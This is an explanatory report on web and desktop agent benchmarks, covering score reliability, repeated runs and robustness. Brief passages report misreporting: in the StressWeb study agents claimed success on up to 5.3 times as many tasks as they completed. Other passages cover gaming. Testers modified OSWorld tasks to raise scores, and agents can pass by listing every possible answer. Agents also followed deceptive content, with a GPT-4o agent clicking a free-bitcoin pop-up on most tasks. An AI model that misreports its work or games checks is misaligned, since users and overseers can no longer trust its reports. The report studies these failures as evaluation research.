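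On VisualWebArena, people sometimes gave up after searching for a post for five or ten minutes, or didn't look through every page to find the cheapest product. Koh and colleagues expected strong agents to do better than people at exhaustive searches like these. The students who attempted OSWorld's tasks had basic computer skills but had not used the programs before, so an agent that beats their 72.36% has done better than newcomers to the software. A regular user might score much higher.

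### What the "Verified" revisions changed

Developers now usually report scores on revised versions of WebArena and OSWorld. Both revisions keep most of the original tasks and mainly change the checks.

In the 15 months after OSWorld's release, XLANG Lab, the group that maintains the test, collected about 300 reports of problems. A team of about ten people spent two months on the fixes, according to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Some of the faults were in the checks. One task was to give the first two paragraphs of a document double line spacing. It should not have mattered whether the agent also changed the empty line between them, but the old check accepted only one version. The writers of another task, changing the background of the programming editor VS Code, had marked it as impossible, but some agents did it by installing an extension.

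Other faults arose because some of OSWorld's Chrome tasks use live public sites rather than a sandbox. Some of these sites have since added CAPTCHAs or changed their layout, and speedtest.net removed the export function that one task needed. Timing caused further failures. For one document task, the setup program pressed the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If LibreOffice was still loading, as it might be on a slow computer, the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place, which could lower its score.

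XLANG Lab also found that some testers had modified tasks to get higher scores. It now runs agents itself on a shared cloud platform for developers who want a verified result. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page, eight tasks that use Google Drive can still fail during setup, which could lower an agent's score by about 2 points.

The software company ServiceNow hosts the revised WebArena. Its team reviewed all 812 tasks, along with their reference answers and checks. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* demonstrates the new method with a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent has to reply in a fixed format:

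- the type of work it did, here retrieving data
- whether it succeeded, or the reason it could not
- the data, here 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5 orders

A program converts the agent's answer to a standard form, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month, and compares it with the stored answer. For tasks like opening a page or changing something, the program checks a recording of the requests the browser sent to the site. Testers can score an attempt without keeping the site running, and can rescore old recordings when a check improves.

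The fixed format prevents failures over wording, such as the rejected answer about Acadia National Park. It also prevents some false passes, such as when an agent in the original WebArena passed a data-retrieval task just by opening the right page. ServiceNow removed all model judges and, according to its *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, wrote the expected answer format into the tasks. *WebArena Verified*, the paper on the revision, reports about 11% fewer false failures for the one agent tested.

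Because of these changes, scores on a Verified version aren't directly comparable with scores on the original. An agent that behaved identically on both could score higher on the Verified version because a check now accepts its answer, or lower because just opening a page is no longer enough to pass. Clearer instructions may also make a task easier. Relating the two sets of scores would require running the same agents on both versions.

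The revisions do not remove every fault. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that can create a forum post through the site's programming interface. The old check would have found the post, but the new check in WebArena-Verified would mark the task as failed because the browser never sends the request it looks for. This problem may become more common as agents rely more on code and less on clicking.

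Even the number of tasks can vary between testers. *Web$hell* (2026) uses 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks because the team could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need.

### Where the scores stand

The table shows the results that OpenAI published in March 2026, with the human baselines from the original tests.

| | OSWorld-Verified | WebArena-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | 65.4% |
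| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7%, or 74.0% with full-resolution screenshots | — |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 67.3% |
| People, on the original test | 72.4% | 78.2% |

GPT-5.4 seems to have done about as well on OSWorld-Verified as students who were new to the software. OpenAI says it surpassed human performance, but the difference is 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 6. The human score also comes from the original tasks, and people might score higher now that the benchmark's team has corrected the checks and clarified some instructions.

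The same GPT-5.3-Codex model scored 9 points higher, a gain of about 34 tasks, with a setting that preserves the screenshots' original resolution. If GPT-5.2 ran at the lower resolution, sharper images could explain about 9 of the 28 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. That would still leave nearly 20 points, well outside the margin of about 7.

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the score rose by 28 points on the desktops of OSWorld-Verified but by only 2 on the website copies of WebArena-Verified, which is within the margin of about 5. One possible reason is that OSWorld-Verified requires precise clicks on a screenshot, whereas GPT-5.4 could also use the page's code on WebArena-Verified. Better vision should therefore help much more on OSWorld-Verified.

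Scores on OSWorld-Verified began rising before these models. When XLANG Lab ran agents on the revised test in July 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 43.9%. CoACT-1, an agent with a more elaborate scaffold, had the highest score, at 60.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 14 points higher than CoACT-1, and the margin of error for that difference is about 7 points.

Steel.dev ranks WebTactix, an agent that uses the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, first among 52 systems on the original WebArena. WebTactix completed 594 of the 812 tasks, or 73.2%, while GPT-4 completed 117 in 2023. Its developers report 74.34% because they leave out 13 tasks without a result. GPT-5.4's score of 67.3% is hard to compare with WebTactix's because the two agents faced different checks.

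### Why GPT-5.5 scored only 31%

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a coded check and a scaffold can lower a strong model's score. Gan, He and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks that other researchers had selected from WebArena, then manually reviewed every run that the original check had failed. They changed a verdict only if the state of the site, the screenshots or the answer showed that the agent had done what the user asked.

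In all four settings, the scaffold kept a written memory of the agent's progress. In two of them, GPT-5.5 also received a guide to the site that listed useful routes and the fields to fill in.

| Setting | Step budget | Coded check | After human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| Memory | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
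| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The check had rejected between 16% and 25% of the successes that the review identified. Its results were also misleading about the effect of the step budget. By the check's count, the agent without a guide completed 43 tasks with 25 steps and 49 with 15. After the review, the difference was one task.

Gan and colleagues looked for successes that the check had missed but did not review the runs it had passed, so their corrections could only raise the scores. In the study by Lù and Kazemnejad, about 16% of the runs that coded checks passed were really failures. If the same share were wrong here, about 8 of the 51 passes in the best setting would be failures, and the true success rate would be around 33%, not 38%.

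Both figures are low for GPT-5.5, which completed 89.4% of Online-Mind2Web's live tasks in Microsoft's CUAWright scaffold. The lower scores are probably due to the scaffold used here. At each step, it gave GPT-5.5 a simplified version of the page's code and required one action in a fixed format. Of the 102 failures in the best setting, 32 came from scrolling up and down without finding new information, and another 9 from actions the software could not execute. In one run, GPT-5.5 had found the driving time the user wanted by the fourth step, but then gave its final action in an invalid format.

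If GPT-5.5 had completed those 41 tasks, it would have scored 63%, close to GPT-5.4's result on WebArena-Verified. This is only an illustration, since some of the runs would have failed for other reasons. A second comparison also suggests that the scaffold was limiting the model's performance. According to the coded check, GPT-5.5 completed 43 tasks, and Qwen3.5 9B, a far smaller model, completed 31 with the same memory and 25 steps. The difference is within the margin of error of about 9 points.

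Other failures were ordinary mistakes. GPT-5.5 entered the dates for a February sales report but stopped without running it, and in 13 runs the agent answered before it had the evidence.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) found a similarly large effect of the scaffold on a new set of websites. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks with GenericAgent, a simple scaffold in which the model picks one action at a time, and 48.0% with OpenCode, a coding agent with a browser attached. The two setups also had different tools for audio and video, which may account for some of the gap.

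### Whether lenient checks could explain the rise

Lenient judging is a much less plausible explanation for high scores on WebArena than on WebVoyager. Suppose that agents had not improved at all since 2023 and still completed 14.4% of the tasks. For WebTactix to score 73.2%, the check would have to pass about 69% of its failed runs:

(73.2 − 14.4) ÷ (100 − 14.4) = 0.69

The known false passes are much narrower than that. An agent can pass an impossible task by giving up, or pass some tasks by opening a page without reading it. Where a check only looks for certain words, an agent might also pass by listing every possible answer. To prevent this, Koh and colleagues added a rule to VisualWebArena that lets a check fail an answer containing a forbidden item.

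Newer agents may also have learned to phrase their answers in the form that the check accepts, but this probably explains only part of their gain. In Lù and Kazemnejad's study, coded checks missed 44% of real successes. If the original check missed the same share of GPT-4's successes, GPT-4 really completed about 26% of the tasks in 2023, which is still 47 points below WebTactix's score.

This argument depends on developers having used the original checks, and not all of them did. *Surfer 2* (2025), the paper on H Company's agent, describes a WebArena evaluation in which five copies of GPT-4.1 voted on whether some answers were correct. Such a score has some of the same weaknesses as one from a live test.

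Being able to reset a site also helps only if testers do it. Zhou and colleagues noted that many tasks only involve reading information and don't need a reset afterward. But according to Kerboua and colleagues, WebArena keeps changes from one task to the next, so an agent that deletes some reviews could change the correct answer to a later question about them. Gan and colleagues reset the sites before their evaluation and still found at least one task in which an earlier run might have affected the result. A few such cases can't explain a rise of nearly 60 points, but they could matter when two agents' scores are close.

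### A few public sites

Tuning an agent to the test is harder to rule out than lenient checking. WebArena has six sites, and anyone can download them, practice on them and read the tasks. A developer can learn where the sales reports are in the store's administration pages and put that in a prompt. H Company added short instructions for each category of site when it evaluated Surfer 2, loosely following OpenAI's use of separate prompts for different sites.

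With 25 steps, the guides in the WebArena-Lite review raised the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completed from 57 to 63, a difference that could easily be chance. They had a clearer effect on speed, cutting the average number of actions from 15.0 to 8.9 on the 20 tasks that GPT-5.5 completed only with a guide. GPT-5.5 also failed 14 tasks with a guide that it had completed without one, in some cases because the guide was incomplete and led it to the wrong page.

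WebArena has effectively fewer than 812 tasks, because many share a template. An agent that can find one customer by phone number can probably find another. If tasks from the same template always succeeded or failed together, the 812 tasks would count as only 241 independent ones, and the margin of error for a score of 67.3% would be about 6 points instead of 3. The real margin is probably between the two, because tasks from one template can differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might copy one named repository but fail to copy all of Facebook's.

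OSWorld has more varied tasks, but they use a small set of programs, and developers can train on those programs. XLANG Lab attributes the success of two of the best-documented models, UI-TARS and OpenCUA, mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. A score on OSWorld may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent would do in an unfamiliar program. Such training is not cheating, because an agent that has practiced with LibreOffice is more useful to anyone who works in it.

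WebArena-Pro is a partial check on tuning, because its 20 hosted sites are new. They imitate services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb, and each of the 300 tasks has its own template. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each running in its own company's coding agent, both completed 62.3%. On the 221 tasks without audio or video, both completed 64.3%, only 3 points below GPT-5.4's score on WebArena-Verified. These models are newer than GPT-5.4, but the tasks are also harder, because Kerboua and colleagues discarded any task that a model-based agent solved on its first attempt. Familiarity with WebArena's six sites therefore can't be the main reason current agents do so much better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

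OSWorld also has a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI. The students who tried the original OSWorld tasks needed a median of less than two minutes each.

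## Repeated runs, altered pages and new tasks

A published success rate usually comes from one set of tasks and often from a single run. A robust agent also succeeds when it repeats the same task, when a page changes in ways that should not matter, and on comparable tasks that its developers did not tune it for. In studies from 2025 and 2026, agents' total scores varied little from run to run, but their results on individual tasks often changed. On altered pages, some agents' scores fell by a few points and others lost most of their score. On one large set of new tasks, newer agents scored much lower than on older tests but still scored higher than the agents of 2024.

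### At least one success, or success every time

Researchers who run each task k times use two measures, defined in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. With a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose that an agent always completes half of its tasks and has an 80% chance on each of the others. Its success rate on a single try is

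0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%

The share of tasks on which all five of five tries succeed is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^5 ≈ 66%

and the share on which at least one succeeds is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2^5) ≈ 99.98%

Other agents could also score 90% on a single try and be more or less dependable than this one:

| Agent | One try | All five tries | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 66% | Nearly 100% |
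| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 59% | Nearly 100% |
| Always completes the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the tries are independent, an agent with a 90% success rate can complete anywhere from 59% to 90% of its tasks on all five of five tries.

Someone who gives an agent the same job every week needs it to succeed every time. Success in at least one of several tries is useful only if a person or a program can tell which try succeeded. H Company's Surfer-H, for example, relied on GPT-4o to check its attempts. Extra tries are also risky when a failed one might buy the wrong item.

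To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes. The estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. The tester then averages the estimates over all the tasks.

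### The same tasks, run again

An agent's score can stay the same across two runs even when many individual results change. As a check, *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle individual parts of an interface, had four models each attempt the same 278 tasks twice. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, completed 52.5% of them each time. But its result changed on 17.3% of the tasks, about 24 from success to failure and 24 from failure to success, so it succeeded both times on only about 44%. Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged 95.1% with Browser-Use, had different results on only about 7 tasks, because an agent with such a high score fails too few tasks for many results to change.

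Live websites add their own variation, but totals there can be stable too. *PersonaTrail* (2026) reports three repeats of a live test with Gemini 3 Flash and the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The standard deviation of the scores was at most 1.4 points. This is about what the worked example would produce on a test of 300 tasks. The average of p(1 − p) over that agent's tasks is 0.08, so its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of

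√(0.08 ÷ 300) ≈ 1.6 points

Luck in a single run is therefore unlikely to explain a 20-point rise, but it could easily reverse the order of two agents one point apart.

*GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reports three runs of 361 desktop tasks with several models. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of the tasks earned some credit in one run and none in another. Two clean starts a minute apart produced different screens, because the clock had changed or a notification had appeared. Later in a run, a slow window or an unexpected dialog could change the effect of the same click.

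*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of repeated desktop tasks. The researchers ran Agent S3, a scaffold built on GPT-5, ten times on each OSWorld task. It completed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so its results varied between runs on about 42%.

They also ran several models three times each. The last column of the table divides the share of tasks completed in all three runs by the single-try success rate. This gives the chance that an agent that succeeds once will also succeed on the next two tries.

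| Model | One try | All three tries | Chance that a success repeats twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 55% |

The models that completed more tasks also repeated their successes more often. If this pattern holds for other models, users of a better agent will benefit from both its higher success rate and its greater consistency. Even so, about one in eight of Claude's successes would not have repeated twice.

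With the temperature set to 0 to remove randomness from the model, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose to 18.0% for OpenCUA and 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell to 16.6% for Qwen. For each model, this share was still lower than the share completed in a single run.

Vague instructions explain some of the inconsistency. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's tasks to state what the coded check would test for. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. An agent may interpret an ambiguous request differently each time, and the check may accept only one interpretation, so the test is partly at fault in those cases. However, the rewritten tasks also gave the agents information that a real user might not provide.

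### Ten versions of one kind of task

Users repeat a kind of task more often than an identical task, for example by filing a report about a different problem each day. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests this kind of repetition on the workplace software ServiceNow, with ten versions of each type of task. A web agent using GPT-5.4 completed 69.4% of the tasks, but all ten versions for only 15.2% of the types, which is consistent with 5 of 33.

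An agent using the same model through a terminal completed all ten versions for 45.5% of the types. With two Claude models, the terminal agent was less consistent than the web agent, so neither agent was more dependable in general. At a success rate of about 70%, a company that wants to hand over a whole category of work would find few categories free of errors.

### Princeton's measure of reliability

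In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, although success rates had risen a lot. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

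That finding depends on how they define consistency. If p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded, the task's consistency score is

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. Rabanser and colleagues chose this measure to keep reliability separate from ability, but as a result an agent can become more useful while its consistency score falls.

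Suppose that an early agent completes 20% of its tasks in all five runs and never completes the others. Its consistency is a perfect 1. A later agent completes 60% of the tasks in all five runs and the other 40% in four runs out of five. Its consistency is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.36 ≈ 0.74

The later agent is less consistent by this measure, but a user can depend on it for three times as many tasks. The number of tasks that agents complete every time can therefore rise greatly even when consistency improves slowly.

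The study also provides little evidence about clicking and scrolling. It uses GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent calls software functions directly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each test and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give different results.

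One Princeton finding relevant to web agents is that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a task and varies its method. On OSWorld, by contrast, the models that repeated their successes most often were also the most successful. The two measures can disagree because Princeton's also counts repeated failures as consistent.

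### Changes in appearance

Cosmetic changes to a page or desktop should not affect whether an agent can complete a task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the look of OSWorld's desktops without changing the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's single-try success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, GPT-5's fell from 57.6% to 56.1%, and Kimi 2.5's rose slightly.

To test whether dependability had changed, they compared three normal runs with a set of one normal run and two altered ones. They counted b, the tasks that the agent completed every time only in the altered set, and c, the tasks that it completed every time only in the normal set. The statistic

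(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

exceeds 3.84 by chance only about 5% of the time. Claude lost 20 more tasks than it gained, which was more than chance would usually produce. GPT-5 lost 10 more than it gained, which was not.

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) found much larger swings. The researchers built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and gave seven agents 15 short tasks such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. They then changed the apps' colors, fonts, language and text, and ran more than 10,000 trials. The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another. Claude Sonnet 4's success at sending a message ranged from 75% to 20%.

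These ranges compare the best and worst of several versions, so chance makes them somewhat wider than the typical effect of a change. Some versions also changed more than the apps' appearance. Kimi-VL did worst when the apps were in German or contained text meant to mislead it, such as a banner announcing that the task was already complete. A dark theme is a fairer test of robustness because it is common on real websites. It clearly lowered the score of UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, but not the score of every agent.

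Websites are also completely redesigned at times. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) presents an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions, each styled after a different period of the web. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version. People completed about 97% of the tasks. Qwen3-VL 8B completed between 20.4% and 27.8% when it read the page's code, but between 2.6% and 21.4% when it worked from screenshots with numbered boxes. The difference is probably because a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its code.

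Training on one design made agents worse at handling others. The text-only model Qwen3 4B completed 18.8% of the tasks on a modern version before training, but only 9.7% after training on the oldest version, where it then completed 23.0%. When Ishmam and Marino instead trained the model on five versions, it completed 29.7% of the tasks on an unseen sixth, compared with 23.0% without training. All the models in this study were small, so the results are better evidence about the risk of narrow training than about current commercial agents.

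### Pop-ups, failed clicks and broken connections

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models under a wider range of problems. The researchers built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran each task on the normal site and under six kinds of interference. The eight models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores are not whole-task success rates but the average share of checkpoints passed, including intermediate steps such as reaching the right page.

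| Condition | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal site | 53.9% | — |
| Hidden or redundant elements in the code | 49.8% | 4 points |
| Clicks and typing sometimes fail | 46.1% | 8 points |
| Moved, rotated or resized elements | 45.8% | 8 points |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 11 points |
| Some buttons need a double click, as the page explains | 31.3% | 23 points |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26.2% | 28 points |

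The people who attempted the tasks passed every checkpoint under all seven conditions. The double-click results show how poorly these agents adapted when an ordinary action stopped working, but few real websites behave that way. The 35% failure rate for actions is also high. Pop-ups and layout changes, which are more typical of ordinary browsing, lowered scores by about 8 to 11 points.

Newer models were not clearly more robust. OpenAI's o4-mini kept 82% of its normal score when pop-ups appeared, while the later GPT-5.2 kept 72%. Both scored low even on normal sites, where GPT-5.2 averaged 66 steps for tasks that took people 7. This suggests that the scaffold suited the models badly. A better one might also help them recover from interference.

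Agents often reported success on tasks they had failed. Bai and colleagues found that, in the worst case, agents reported success on 5.3 times as many tasks as they had completed.

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added faults to existing tests by interfering with the connection between the agent and the websites. A server error showed the agent an error page, and a network error caused a ten-second delay and a failed connection. A person would normally reload the page. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-4o. REAL is a set of hosted replicas of popular websites.

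| Agent and test | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, with advice to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's agent, 643 live tasks | 42.0% | 30% | 2% | 41% |
| SteP, 660 WebArena tasks | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL's basic agent, 112 tasks | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |

A network error ruined almost every WebVoyager run, but advising the agent to refresh the page restored nearly the whole score. The original WebVoyager agent has seven actions, and none of them is a refresh, so the agent may have lacked both the idea of refreshing and a way to do it. The same advice did not help on REAL.

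Deceptive pop-ups were a more serious problem. When one offered free bitcoin on REAL's sites, the GPT-4o agent clicked the button on 109 of 112 tasks. In some runs, an agent then continued its shopping task on the unrelated website that opened.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most of their models handled failed tools and changed data formats well. This does not contradict the results of Kara and colleagues, because Rabanser and colleagues' agents received errors through software functions and many of their models were newer than GPT-4o. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning caused more problems, though the latest models did modestly better than earlier ones.

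### The same agents on WebRetriever

A low score on new tasks can mean that the tasks are harder, the tested agents are old, or developers had tuned the agents to earlier tests. Testing the same agents on both old and new tasks helps separate these explanations.

WebRetriever, which Dong and colleagues published in July 2026, allows such a comparison. In 1,000 of its tasks, an agent must reach the right page without using a search engine, and people judge whether it succeeded. The table compares agents' scores on these tasks with their human-judged scores on Online-Mind2Web. The agents' versions and settings may differ between the two tests.

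| Agent | Online-Mind2Web | WebRetriever |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, computer use | 69.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude 4.5, computer use | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 9.2% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 11.6% |

WebRetriever's tasks are harder than Online-Mind2Web's. SeeAct's score fell by more than two thirds, and tuning to the Online-Mind2Web list cannot explain the drop, because SeeAct is more than a year older than that list. WebRetriever includes specialized sites in finance, health care and manufacturing, and experts in those fields wrote some of the tasks.

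Newer agents' gains carried over to these tasks. Gemini completed about twice as many tasks as SeeAct on Online-Mind2Web and four times as many on WebRetriever. If Gemini's lead had come mainly from familiarity with the older test, it should have shrunk on the new one. Browser Use's score may have dropped only slightly because Dong and colleagues ran a newer version or used a better model.

Unfamiliar websites explain only part of the difficulty. When Dong and colleagues gave Gemini written instructions for each site, its score on these tasks rose from 40.9% to 49.2%, as measured by their judge model, NavEval.

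A further 100 tasks required the agent to report information as well as find it. Unlike most of WebVoyager's short look-up tasks, these could require an agent to read a chart or combine several sources. Gemini reached the right page on 43 of them but completed only 21, and Claude reached the right page on 34 and completed 16.

All of these agents date from 2025 or earlier. After Gemini's result, the highest scores on Online-Mind2Web rose from 69% to more than 97%, but Dong and colleagues did not test the systems that achieved the higher scores. WebRetriever's low scores are therefore evidence of how hard its tasks were for these agents, but not of what the best agents can do at the end of 2026.

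### Browser Use's harder tasks

*Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) describes Browser Use's own set of 100 tasks and reports results for newer models. The company wrote 20 of the tasks to test difficult page controls and took the rest from four existing tests, including 20 from Mind2Web 2, a test of multi-step web navigation. It ran candidate tasks many times and removed those that were too easy, and those that no agent had completed and that were judged impossible by most votes.

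Browser Use's cloud agent scored 78% on this set in January 2026 and 97% on Online-Mind2Web by April. The lower score does not suggest that the agent failed to generalize, because the company chose tasks for this set that earlier agents had found hard. It also does not prove that the agent generalizes well, because the company built the set and uses it to improve its product.

The comparison between models is more useful, because they all ran in the open-source Browser Use library with the same judge. GPT-5 scored 52.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.0%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% in June 2026. The 28-point rise from GPT-5 to Fable 5 is well outside the margin of error, even with only 100 tasks. Yue puts the judge's agreement with people at 87%. The remaining disagreement could move the scores by several points but is unlikely to create a gap this large.

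GPT-5 scored 32.0% with Browser-Use when Princeton's HAL project tested it on Online-Mind2Web. It later scored higher on tasks selected for difficulty, probably because that test used a newer version of Browser-Use, a different judge, or both. The model was the same in both tests, so the increase does not show progress in the model.

The benchmark's later version, 2.1, has 180 long tasks and gives partial credit. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol led with an average of 79.6 out of 100. An agent can earn that average while fully completing fewer than 79.6% of the tasks, so the average is not a success rate.

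### WebVoyager's and SeeAct's original tasks today

No published study appears to have run current models on WebVoyager's original tasks under the original rules, which set a 15-step limit and used human reviewers. The same is true of SeeAct's 90 live tasks.

Many groups have used the WebVoyager tasks under different rules. *WebCoach* (2025), for example, uses Browser Use's built-in check, which compares the result of the agent's last action with the user's request. HAL ran the SeeAct scaffold with newer models, but on the Online-Mind2Web tasks.

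The closest to a repeat of WebVoyager is the run without faults by Kara and colleagues, which scored 42%. They used the original agent and all 643 tasks, but with GPT-4o, a limit of 30 steps and a model as the judge. In 2024, He and colleagues also ran the agent with GPT-4o, and three judge models scored it between 54.9% and 64.1%. The newer result is at least 13 points lower, with a margin of error of about 5 points, even though the agent could take twice as many steps.

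Outdated tasks could explain about half of that drop. If 75 of the tasks with fixed dates had become impossible, and the agent would otherwise have completed 55% of them, its score would fall by

75 × 0.55 ÷ 643 ≈ 6 points

Redesigned sites, CAPTCHAs, a stricter judge or a different version of GPT-4o could account for the rest. Whatever the cause, the 2024 score is an unreliable baseline for agents tested today. A direct test would run GPT-4o and a current model in WebVoyager's original scaffold, with the same updated task list, 15-step limit and human reviewers.
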